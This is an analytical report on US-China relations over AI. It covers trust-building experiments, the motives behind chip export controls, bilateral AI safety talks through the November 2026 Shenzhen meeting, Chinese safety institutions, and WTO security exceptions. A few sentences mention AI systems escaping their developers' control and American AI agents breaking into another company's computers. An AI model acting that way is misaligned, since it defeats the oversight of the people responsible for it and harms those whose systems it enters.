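With these payoffs, the observer in the earlier illustration would refuse to cooperate at 30% and agree at 77%. A state that feared disaster if the other side cheated would need to be more than 50% sure.

Kydd suggests building trust by starting with a smaller exchange. If very little is at stake, hostile players cooperate too, hoping to exploit the other side later. If too much is at stake, well-meaning players will not take the risk. But well-meaning players always have less to lose by cooperating, since they do not want to exploit anyone, so in theory there is some intermediate stake at which only they will cooperate, however little trust there is at the start. For the United States and China, a joint statement about AI risk may put too little at stake to reveal much about either side's intentions, and opening their most advanced projects to each other would be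 too dangerous as a first step.

Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 people, almost all undergraduates at Purdue University. They paired the players at random and told them the chance that their partner was well-meaning, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The pairs played two rounds for money, with the first worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. The players guessed their partner's type after the first round.

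As the theory predicts, a cooperative first move was more likely to come from a well-meaning player when the first round's stakes were higher. Well-meaning players made less than 60% of the cooperative first moves when the first round was worth 0.2 times as much as the second, and nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much. Pairs of well-meaning players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

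However, initial trust mattered more than it should have. When players began with a one-in-three chance that their partner was well-meaning, pairs of well-meaning players still ended in conflict 60–80% of the time at intermediate stakes. The players were undergraduates playing for a dollar with no advisers to consult, so foreign ministries might behave differently. The students also had a much simpler problem, because they knew exactly what each type of partner could gain.

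People who distrust the sender may also interpret a concession differently. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments on how the American public saw the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their beliefs, so costly signals pushed opinions further apart. Bayes' rule implies something similar even for someone who reasons perfectly. In the table, the most reassuring act brings an observer who started at 5% only to the other observer's starting point.

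Trust in the United States may already be low in China. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* reports that 83% of Chinese respondents in the spring of 2025 did not see the United States as a friend. This is public rather than official opinion, and people can see a country as unfriendly and still believe that it fears AI. But if officials share this attitude, a single American gesture is unlikely to convince them.

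### When self-interest explains enough

In the early 1970s the social psychologist Harold Kelley described the discounting principle, which holds that people give less weight to one possible cause of an act when they can see another plausible cause. For example, readers of a favorable restaurant review will be less sure that the critic likes the food if the critic owns the restaurant.

Suppose that a state will adopt chip controls if it is worried about safety, has a strategic interest in them, or both. An observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the state is worried and, independently, a 60% chance that it has the strategic interest. After seeing the controls, the observer should raise the probability that the state is worried to 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.4), or about 42%. If the observer then learns for certain that the strategic interest exists, that probability should return to 30%.

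Because the United States has a strategic interest in the controls, they are not evidence that it is worried about safety. But that interest is no reason to think the worry is feigned. Discounting alone should therefore leave an observer unsure whether safety is a real reason. Concluding that safety is a pretext requires further evidence, such as conduct that a worried state would probably avoid. Some Chinese commentators on Amodei's proposal in September 2026 went further than the principle allows by treating an American interest in staying ahead as if it disproved the concern for safety.

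In an experiment reported in *Do donor motives matter?*, Alrababa'h, Myrick and Webb (2020) told people in the Donbas, the conflict region of eastern Ukraine, that foreign powers gave aid either to relieve suffering or to gain more power and influence there. The stated motive changed support for European Union aid but had no effect on views of Russian aid. Some people saw strategic aid as a stabilizing force and could view it even more favourably than humanitarian aid.

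Sinanoglu (2025), in *Strategic Humanitarian Aid, Trust in Europe and Support for Authoritarianism*, found something similar in an online experiment with about 1,400 people in Turkey. The experiment compared unconditional disaster aid, aid tied to specific projects, and aid that Europe openly gave to prevent an influx of refugees. It also included government propaganda that dismissed such aid as sinister and hypocritical.

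Openly self-interested aid made supporters of the Turkish government, who tended to be nationalist and suspicious of Europe, more trusting of European organisations and less inclined to believe in conspiracies. They already assumed that Europe was acting in its own interest, so an open admission left them with less to suspect. But self-interested aid made opponents of the government more sceptical of trade and less willing to engage with foreign media.

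These results suggest that American candour about wanting a lead could make Beijing more likely to believe other American statements. But Beijing could trust Washington's honesty without trusting its intentions. When a donor admits to selfish reasons, the recipient still gets the aid, but if Washington admitted that it wanted to hold China back, China would still be denied the chips and Beijing would have good reason to believe the admission. Candour could still help in negotiations, because each side would know what the other was trying to protect.

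### Who gives the reason

Some people reject a message because of who sends it. Gruffydd-Jones (2018), in *Citizens and Condemnation*, tested this on 1,200 Chinese internet users in February 2016. One group read that a US spokeswoman had criticized the state of women's rights in China and called on the government to improve them. A second group read the same words attributed to an African Union spokeswoman, and a control group read nothing. All three groups then said whether they agreed that women's rights in China were not good enough.

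The American criticism made people about 6.6 percentage points less likely to agree than the control group, and about 7.7 points less willing to sign a petition for improvements. The same criticism from the African Union had no measurable effect. The American criticism therefore made people less concerned about a real problem, even though over half the control group thought it existed.

Gruffydd-Jones found little sign that general dislike of the United States caused the reaction. People who viewed the country positively were, if anything, more affected. The reaction was concentrated among those who distrusted the US government's policy towards China, and it was stronger in people with more national pride. In interviews with 100 people that spring, many said that the United States would make such comments only to attack China. Interviewees often considered the African Union's concern genuine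 but hypocritical.

At the end of the survey, respondents who had read a criticism also read that the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government, not the Chinese people. The effect of American criticism then disappeared, though this may be partly because respondents were answering the question for a second time. Still, the result suggests that people react most strongly when they think a foreign country is attacking their nation. Chip controls are hard to present as aimed only at the government, because they apply to commercial companies headquartered in China.

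State media can use this reaction. Gruffydd-Jones counted at least 228 reports of foreign human rights pressure on China in *People's Daily* between 1979 and 2011. The newspaper reported pressure mainly when it came from the United States, especially when tension was high, and it covered some criticism that had received little attention abroad. A Chinese editor could treat an American warning about Chinese AI the same way.

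Chinese readers may find the safety message more persuasive as news than as American advice. In *Call Me By Your Name*, Gruffydd-Jones (2025) ran two experiments in which Chinese respondents read about racial discrimination in the United States. The news had propaganda benefits for the Chinese government, but it also made respondents more supportive of minority rights and more critical of their own country's record. By analogy, reports that American AI systems have escaped their developers' control might persuade Chinese readers of the danger without their having to trust an American adviser. Neither experiment was about technology, so this is only a hypothesis.

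### Would China resent the controls whatever the reason?

A sceptic could reply that the reasons for the controls hardly matter. Losing access to chips costs a Chinese company the same amount whether the US government fears AI or China, and people tend to resent whoever imposes a loss on them. If the loss alone explains the resentment, removing the strategic reasons from the US case for controls would do very little to increase trust.

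Experiments in Russia give this view some support. Frye (2017), in *Are sanctions pushing Russians to ‘rally around the flag’?*, surveyed 1,600 Russians in January 2017. Reminding people that the United States had imposed sanctions, without mentioning a reason, reduced their support for the United States. Frye gives the drop as 20 percentage points but appears to mean 0.20 on a five-point scale. When interviewers suggested to another group that Donald Trump might weaken the sanctions, support for the United States rose above the baseline by somewhat more than the reminder had lowered it.

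Reasons made more difference to how people saw their own government. On the same kind of scale, average support for the Russian leadership was 3.59 among people who received no information, 3.71 among those reminded of the sanctions, and 3.95 among those also told that the sanctions followed the annexation of Crimea. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant. An earlier survey of 2,000 people also found that reminders of sanctions alone had no significant effect. According to *Economic sanctions and public opinion*, the published version of this research, respondents reacted more strongly to the annexation than to the sanctions.

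However, the sanctions responded to Russia's annexation of Crimea, which most Russians approved of. The experiment measured how people respond when they hear what the sanctions were punishing. With chip controls, the uncertainty is about what the United States wants, and the experiment did not test how people would respond to different accounts of that.

Evidence from China is closer in subject but still does not isolate the effect of motives. For *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, Steinberg and Tan (2023) ran three survey experiments there between 2019 and 2021, during the US-China trade war. They argue that one country's protectionism reduces public support for free trade in general, as well as for trade with that country. If people respond to chip controls in the same way, the controls could also damage cooperation with countries that had no part in the decision.

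China Focus' *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports a poll in which respondents preferred restricting rare earth exports over investing in China's own chip industry as a response to US chip export sanctions. They supported retaliation even if it harmed the Chinese economy. Preferring retaliation over self-sufficiency looks like resentment, though respondents may also have remembered that rare earth restrictions worked in 2025.

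Part of that resentment may be about status. In The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026), Nick Zeller, co-author of a survey by the Carter Center and Emory University, said that the Chinese public believes it is "living in a G2 world", with China and the United States in a class of their own. People who see their country as an equal of the United States may object to any rule that lets the United States decide what their country can buy. That objection would apply to a unilateral limit even if everyone accepted the reason for it, but not to a shared one.

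None of these studies gave people different reasons for the same chip control and then measured how much they trusted the United States. The poll that mentions chips was about retaliation, and the experiments that varied motives were about aid. The participants were all ordinary citizens or students. Chinese leaders have better information, have far more practice in judging American statements, and are only loosely accountable to public opinion.

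Resentment and distrust can both be real, and they affect different decisions. A government can retaliate because a control hurts it, whatever the reason for the control. When it considers an agreement to limit its own AI development, it has to predict whether the United States would keep its commitments, which depends partly on American motives. Malaysia, for example, resented the burden of the licensing rule but was still willing to help with enforcement.

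The sceptic has a strong point that if Beijing would have disbelieved a pure safety argument anyway, adding strategic reasons lost almost no trust there. In the table, an observer who starts at 5% falls only to 3% after watching the United States deny chips and expand its own compute. The loss is larger among people who were initially undecided, who could include officials in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, as well as scientists and company staff in China.

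### Less trusted or less legitimate?

An act can have a selfish motive and still be right. Philosophers and lawyers have debated this most fully in connection with humanitarian intervention, the use of force by states to stop mass atrocities in another country. Intervening states nearly always have interests of their own, and critics have long suspected them of using human rights as a pretext. In 1999, China told the UN Security Council that such interventions promoted "hegemonism under the pretext of human rights" (Goodman 2006, *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War*). China's suspicion of the motives behind the chip controls therefore has a precedent.

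Many writers accept mixed motives for intervention as long as the humanitarian one comes first. Jeangène Vilmer (2007), in *Humanitarian Intervention and Disinterestedness*, rejects this test because nobody outside a government can rank its motives at the time it acts. Anyone who relies on the ranking has to take the government's word for it. Approval by many states does not solve this, since their interests may simply coincide. The same is true of the chip controls, because Japan and the Netherlands could have adopted similar rules for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

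Jeangène Vilmer instead proposes a test of consistency, under which self-interest is acceptable as long as it does not work against the humanitarian goal. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia and Tanzania's invasion of Uganda, both under way in 1979, helped the victims of murderous governments even though the invaders were defending themselves.

By this standard, a strategic motive alone does not make the chip controls illegitimate. Denying chips to a careless developer could both preserve the American lead and make everyone safer. The two aims would conflict if, for example, China offered to accept verifiable limits on its AI development in return for access to chips. If the US government refused only to preserve its lead, it would be putting that lead ahead of safety. The controls would then be harder to justify on safety grounds, whatever their original motive.

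Brown observes that people who demand pure motives generally end up concluding that no humanitarian intervention has ever taken place. People saved from the Rwandan genocide in 1994 would hardly have cared why their rescuers came. This argument is persuasive in an emergency, when the benefit is immediate and obvious. But the benefit of a chip control is preventing an accident that might never have happened anyway, and the companies that lose the chips cannot see what they have been saved from. They also have to live with the supplier's policy for years, so they care about its motives as a guide to what it will do next.

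Motives can also differ from intentions. An intention is what someone is trying to bring about, and a motive is why they want it. A surgeon may operate for the money while intending to cure the patient. Drawing on the just war tradition, Bellamy argues in *Motives, outcomes, intent and the legitimacy of humanitarian intervention* (2004) that intentions are vital to judging whether an intervention is legitimate. On this view, an American official who supports chip controls out of rivalry could still intend to reduce the danger from AI. But if the intention is to hold back Chinese industry generally, a reduction in danger would be a side effect and could not justify the policy in the same way.

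Outsiders can learn something about a government's intentions from how it designs a policy, since people who want a result usually take the steps needed to get it. If a government wanted safer AI, outsiders would expect it to care about how safely its own developers build AI too. The same conduct therefore bears on both legitimacy and trust.

Many states oppose any legal right of humanitarian intervention without the Security Council's approval because they fear it would be used as a pretext. Goodman argues, from empirical research on war, that such a right should in important respects discourage wars with ulterior motives. One reason may be that leaders who publicly justify a war as a rescue partly tie their hands, in Fearon's terms, by giving their own citizens a standard by which to judge it.

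Publicly justifying the controls on safety grounds could similarly constrain American policy, even if some officials did so cynically. If Washington said it restricted chips to prevent a loss of control over AI, American voters and foreign governments could ask why it allowed the same risk at home. US officials have not given that reason for the controls, so critics cannot yet hold them to it.

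## Has the dispute over chips stopped US-China cooperation on AI safety?

The dispute has not stopped the two governments from talking about AI safety. Their presidents discussed AI risks in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, three days after Washington announced tighter chip controls. But they have agreed only to hold talks, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government has promised to slow its AI development or to let the other inspect it. Distrust over chips may be one reason cooperation has stayed limited.

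### Talks and chip controls since 2023

| Date | Step | Chip measures at the time | Public link between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley declaration on AI safety | BIS had extended the controls two weeks earlier | China had criticized supply-chain restrictions in general terms |
| May 2024 | First official US-China AI talks, in Geneva | 2023 controls in force; Washington had just revoked some licences to supply Huawei | China protested during the talks |
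| November 2024 | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons | 2023 controls in force; memory chip controls followed 16 days later | Xi complained at the same meeting |
| May 2026 | Agreement in Beijing to open an AI dialogue | H200 sales allowed case by case, but held up by Beijing | Bessent credited the US lead for the talks |
| September 2026 | Formal dialogue and incident line | As in May | None in the agreed wording on AI |
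| November 2026 | Shenzhen meeting | Remote access rule announced three days earlier | Bessent said competition would not affect the military agreement |

Beijing complained about the controls around each of the first three steps, but did not make relief from them a condition for taking part. In October 2023, the day after BIS extended the controls, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed using unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain. Two weeks later, China signed the Bletchley declaration with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but did not require its signatories to act.

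The Geneva talks of 14 May 2024 are the best evidence that the chip dispute hinders cooperation on AI safety. The Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry, the American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and no second round took place under President Biden. However, the two-year gap before the next agreement also included an American election, a change of government and a trade war, any of which could have ended the talks. Biden and Xi still made some progress in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi criticized the American "small yard, high fence" policy at the same meeting.

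Talks resumed after Washington relaxed the controls. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reported that four months later the two sides had signed nothing.

The two governments made more progress in September, when Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng agreed on a formal dialogue and an incident line, which the two presidents confirmed at the White House on 25 September. The line is for incidents that threaten national security, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). Beijing was willing to discuss AI risks with the American government even though, less than two weeks earlier,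 it had dismissed Amodei's proposal to slow AI down.

According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the September discussions of AI were part of the wider economic and trade consultations. Negotiators could therefore easily have proposed an AI incident hotline in exchange for chips or tariff cuts. Neither government has disclosed such a proposal.

The two governments described their agreement differently. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The difference hardly matters in itself, but it is a reason to be cautious when only one government reports an agreement.

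### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

The remote access rule of 16 November severely tested the new dialogue. Bessent had negotiated the dialogue, and his department had helped write the rule. China's foreign and commerce ministries condemned the rule the next day, but their statements, as reported by Xinhua and Global Times, did not mention the AI dialogue. A day later, Xi was promoting AI cooperation, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026).

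When the presidents met, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which does not mention chips. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on the value of "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

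Bessent was more specific, saying that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua reported Xi's words as a call for coordination and did not mention military operations. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how such a rule would work.

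It is unclear whether the presidents discussed chips. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that the spying allegations involving Jensen Huang had not come up in the meeting. However, Diniar (2026), in *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok, Trump Akui Sempat Singgung Mundurnya Bos*, reported that Trump said he had brought up Huang's departure from Nvidia with Xi. Both accounts could be true, since the presidents also had lunch together. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

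On 10 November, before the meeting, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention testing. The chip rule may have made Beijing less willing to discuss it, but the officials may instead not have been ready, or may have left it to later technical talks.

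Beijing also had reasons to stay friendly that had nothing to do with AI safety. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that officials in Beijing attributed the latest restrictions partly to divisions within the Trump administration. If so, it made sense for them to protest to the departments and stay on good terms with the president. The two governments also had a trade truce to extend before 10 January 2027. The dialogue may therefore have survived more because Beijing valued its relationship with Trump than because it valued the dialogue itself.

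### When Beijing did break off talks

China has broken off other talks with the United States and publicly said why. On 17 July 2024, its foreign ministry announced that it had suspended consultations on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. It said the United States was entirely responsible. Two years earlier, China suspended talks on climate change and drugs and cancelled several military meetings after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

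Beijing has responded to chip controls differently, mostly with trade measures such as limits on mineral exports. The same difference appears in Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, in which Xi urged the United States to "avoid major disruptions" to relations over Taiwan but gave no similar warning about chips.

The obvious explanation is that Beijing cares more about Taiwan, which it claims as its own territory, than about chips. Another is that the two sets of talks differed in value to Beijing. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and has long been reluctant to discuss limits on them, so it gave up little by suspending the consultations. The AI dialogue may give it early warning of dangerous American systems, which it would lose by walking out. Beijing could therefore deeply resent the chip controls and still find the dialogue too useful to end.

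China suspended climate talks with the United States in 2022 during a dispute over Taiwan, even though climate change endangers both countries. It later resumed them, but AI safety talks would presumably be just as vulnerable to suspension in another Taiwan crisis.

Some cooperation remained possible even after China openly linked arms control talks to another dispute. Four months after China suspended the arms control consultations, Xi joined Biden in affirming human control over nuclear weapons. The two leaders could still agree on a short statement of principle while detailed talks about each side's arsenal were not possible.

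### Safety institutions inside China

Chinese work on the risks of advanced AI has grown while the chip controls have been in force. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, and the second version, a year later, gave more attention to loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a more technical framework for developers of frontier models. It sets "red lines" that developers should not let their models cross, and "yellow lines" as early warnings, for dangers including cyber-attacks, biological weapons and AI systems that escape human control.

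The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, brings together universities and research institutes and acts as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It has no regulatory power, but it gives foreign researchers an organisation to deal with. That could be useful if the US and Chinese governments start comparing methods for testing models.

The most recent addition is a report on frontier AI safety by a committee of the World Internet Conference, which China hosts in Wuzhen. *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes the committee as an international group affiliated with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator in practice. MacCarthy says the report uses Western-style vocabulary and threat assessments. He concludes that China seems ready to move beyond regulating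 the content AI systems produce and to address cyber risks, biological weapons and human control of AI.

These developments are evidence against the idea that Chinese institutions treat AI safety as merely an American pretext. They are weaker evidence that Chinese companies build AI safely, because the technical frameworks are voluntary and few companies have published test results. They also do not rule out that foreign pressure had an effect. Chinese experts may have adopted Western terms partly to gain influence over international rules, which they could want whether or not they feared the technology.

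### Why the talks survived

One explanation is that both governments became more frightened. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few organisations access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society, in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, says China's official response was sceptical at first, treating the model's abilities as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. She says officials then became more worried that American companies might develop powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed.

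This fits the timing, because the agreement to open talks came about a month after the release. It also suggests that suspicion of American motives can lead to cooperation, since one of Beijing's fears was an American monopoly on these tools. But Lee adds that Beijing sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead and will probably promote them while regulating them. Fear of accidents is therefore unlikely to make China accept a general slowdown.

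Bessent gave a different explanation, telling CNBC in May that the two countries could have the discussion because the United States was "in the lead". According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he doubted that there would be talks if China were ahead, and said that Washington would put American best practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world". His explanation is close to Anthropic's argument that a large lead makes talks more likely to succeed. If he is right, the chip controls would help cooperation.

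The record gives that argument little support. In May 2024 the United States probably had a larger lead, and its controls allowed only chips much weaker than the H200, yet the Geneva talks led nowhere. The talks went further in 2026, when Chinese models were closer to the frontier. China also showed little interest in the chips Washington was offering, and after Shenzhen Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders". A lead may still have made Washington more comfortable about talking, but that would not show that the controls changed China's behaviour.

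China's reluctance to buy American chips could also mean that the dispute matters less to Beijing than its protests suggest. MacCarthy argues that Chinese authorities do not want these chips in their AI systems because the United States could exploit the dependence, and that they would rather accept a temporary gap while Huawei catches up. But Lee says that China's leading AI companies want the computing power. The researcher Kyle Chan also said in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026) that the controls were slowing Chinese labs in the near term. Beijing therefore still stood to gain from looser controls, and could have asked for them as a condition of talks.

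The simplest explanation is that the two sides chose subjects that need little trust. Either can receive a warning about a runaway AI system without believing the other's reasons for the chip controls. A promise to keep humans involved in major military operations is easy to make if commanders already intend to do so. The dialogue covers testing methods and incidents "without a commitment to slow AI development" (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). As in Kydd's model, cooperation with such low stakes reveals little about either side's intentions.

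The incident line could eventually need more trust than that, because a government that reports an accident tells its rival what its systems can do and where its safeguards failed. If American AI agents broke into another company's computers again, Washington would have to decide whether to tell Beijing before knowing how far the attack had spread. Frequent, prompt and accurate warnings would be much better evidence of cooperation than the line's existence.

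### How much further might they have gone?

The record cannot show how much deeper cooperation would have been without the chip controls. The October 2022 controls or their successors were in force at every step since Bletchley, so there is no comparable period without them. Before 2022 the two governments had no formal talks on AI safety, but AI systems were also much weaker and fewer officials worried about them. Comparing periods of strict and relaxed controls doesn't help much, because the 2026 talks followed both a relaxation and the release of Mythos, and either could have brought the two sides together.

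Distrust over chips is most likely to have prevented the kinds of cooperation that would make one side vulnerable to the other. For example, Paul Triolo, also writing for DigiChina, suggested that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of powerful AI. Chinese companies might then use American models to find and repair weaknesses in their power grids and telephone networks. The United States would have to trust China not to use the same models for attacks, and China would have to let American systems examine its infrastructure. Officials who believe the other side is trying to weaken their country would probably refuse both.

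But the two governments might have stopped short of such measures anyway. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and on the day of the Shenzhen meeting he said he opposed strong regulation of AI. China wants to spread AI throughout its economy. Each government therefore has its own reasons to avoid binding limits, and those reasons don't depend on the chip controls.

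Better evidence would be a specific proposal, such as joint testing of a dangerous capability, that one government refused, citing the controls. Neither government has publicly reported such a refusal. But diplomats seldom publish failed offers, and a proposal that officials never made because they expected a refusal would leave no trace.

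## How have trade law and earlier export-control groups separated security from pretext?

World Trade Organization (WTO) panels, which hear trade disputes between governments, have rejected some security claims. None has ruled on the chip controls, and the US government denies that any panel could. Governments that restrict trade to protect life or health face a stricter test than those that cite security. The present controls would probably fail that test because they depend on where a company is headquartered rather than how safely it builds AI.

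Earlier export-control groups had little success persuading excluded states by stating the purpose of their controls. The states that changed their minds mostly did so after a group admitted them or made an exception for them.

### What the trade rules forbid and excuse

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) dates from 1947 and is now part of the WTO's rules. Under Article I, a member that gives an advantage to exports bound for one country must give it to similar exports bound for every other member. Article XI bans most export restrictions other than taxes, and mentions export licences by name. The chip controls appear to break both articles, but Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, considers this a close call because panels have never decided how either article applies to security-based export controls. A 1999 precedent favours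 China, because the panel held that an import licence is itself a restriction if officials are free to refuse it.

A government that breaks these rules can plead an exception. Article XX(b) covers measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. Under the opening clause of Article XX, reproduced in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, a government may not apply such a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or as a "disguised restriction on international trade".

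GATT Article XXI(b) lets a state take action that it "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must concern nuclear materials, concern trade in arms or other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or be taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations".

| Question | Article XX(b), life and health | Article XXI(b), security |
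|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether the measure is necessary? | The panel | Mostly the state that took it |
| Do milder alternatives matter? | Yes, if they are reasonably available and protect as well | No |
| May a state single out one country? | Only if conditions there differ in a relevant way | Yes |
| May a state withhold evidence? | Not under Article XX itself | Yes, if it considers disclosure harmful to its security |

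Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis point out in *The National Security Exception at the WTO* that Article XXI limits when a state may act but not what means it may use. A government that cites security can therefore single out a rival without having to treat equal dangers alike, as it would if it cited safety.

The military rationale for the chip controls belongs under Article XXI, and the fear of losing control of AI belongs under Article XX(b). The goal of staying ahead in an industry fits neither exception well, because it is economic unless the government can connect it to a military danger.

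### How panels have tested security claims

When Czechoslovakia complained about American export licences in 1949, its delegate warned that countries might restrict trade "on the pretext of national security" (GATT Contracting Parties, *Summary Record of the Twenty-Second Meeting*, 1949). He said the United States had stretched the term "war material" so far that no one knew what it covered. The American delegate replied that the controls affected only 200 of 3,000 groups of exports. The Biden administration later defended its "small yard" of controls on similar grounds.

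The GATT governments rejected Czechoslovakia's complaint against the United States by 17 votes to 1, with three abstentions. The delegates of the United States and China's Nationalist government both voted. Britain's delegate said that every country must have the last word on its own security. According to the WTO's *Article XXI*, Czechoslovakia denied that the decision was legally valid and considered itself free to protect its own interests. The State Department's *Termination of Obligations between the United States and Czechoslovakia under GATT* covers the end of the two countries' GATT obligations to each other in 1951.

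Seventy years passed before a panel interpreted Article XXI. Russia had restricted road and rail traffic from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and argued that no panel could review the restrictions once it had invoked its security. The panel disagreed in WTO's *Russia: Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a blog post, quotes the main passages, which set out a test in four steps:

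1. The panel itself decides whether one of the situations in Article XXI(b) exists. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. "Political or economic differences" are not enough on their own, as Allen & Overy's *WTO issues ruling on Russian sanctions on Ukraine* notes.
2. The state chooses its essential security interests, but must describe them well enough to show that they are genuine. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more specific the state has to be.
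3. The state must act in good faith. It may not escape its obligations by "re-labelling trade interests" as security interests.
4. The measures must meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility" as protection for those interests.

Russia passed the panel's test because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency, and the panel considered it irrelevant who had caused it. *Separating the political from the economic* argues that the panel's reasoning about plausibility was circular, and finds obvious economic motives for the restrictions. If that is right, a government with a real security crisis can get commercially useful restrictions past a panel fairly easily.

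Panels can still reject a weak claim at the plausibility step. Saudi Arabia refused to prosecute a broadcaster for pirating a Qatari television network's programmes, and defended the refusal under an identical security exception in the WTO's intellectual property agreement. In 2020 a panel accepted that the country faced an emergency and had a real interest in preventing terrorism. It also excused Saudi measures that kept Qataris from hiring lawyers there, but found no plausible link between tolerating piracy and protecting people from terrorism.

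In December 2022 the United States lost at an earlier step, the question of whether an emergency existed. China had challenged the tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium that President Trump imposed in 2018, citing national security. The panel found that the United States had not acted in time of war or other emergency (WTO (2022)), and that exempting countries such as Australia and Brazil broke Article I. Another panel ruled the same month on an American requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as Chinese. That panel defined an emergency more narrowly, as a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states, and found that the dispute over human rights in Hong Kong fell short of one.

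Neither panel had to decide whether the American security reasons were a pretext. A panel that finds no emergency can rule against a government without calling it insincere, which is diplomatically convenient but leaves the government's motive unresolved.

### Washington's view that the exception is self-judging

The United States considers Article XXI self-judging, meaning only the state invoking it can decide whether it applies. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) rejected the steel rulings on the day they appeared. USTR (2022) said the United States had held for more than seven decades that WTO panels cannot review questions of national security. Johnson, in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, calls this claim at best a self-serving reinterpretation of history.

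The 1949 record partly supports Johnson. The American delegate invoked the security exception, but he asked the other governments to dismiss the complaint because the facts did not support it, and so invited them to judge the facts. The British delegate's position was closer to Washington's current one.

Washington also has an argument from the text. Article XXI includes the words "which it considers necessary" and Article XX does not, so the drafters evidently meant to give states more freedom over security. The 2019 panel accepted that states have this freedom in choosing a measure, but not in deciding whether an emergency exists. Under Washington's reading, any government could end a case by invoking the exception, which would make it useless as a check on pretexts.

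The United States appealed the steel rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since 2019 because Washington blocked new appointments. The appeal therefore put the disputes on hold indefinitely, according to *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, by the law firm Wiley. Washington also said it would ask the WTO's members for an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI.

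### China's complaint over chips

China filed its complaint about the chip controls on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings. The case, DS615, had not gone to a panel when Jaffe published his article in 2026. China has asked only for consultations, the compulsory first stage. It has expanded its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025. The United States let Taiwan join the talks but refused Russia.

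China alleges that the controls violate Articles I and XI, among other breaches. It calls them a disguised restriction on trade and argues that they exceed the limits of Article XXI because Washington uses them to preserve its technological leadership. As evidence, it cites the Export Control Reform Act's language about American leadership in science and technology. The United States replied that national security is a political matter that WTO dispute settlement cannot review or resolve.

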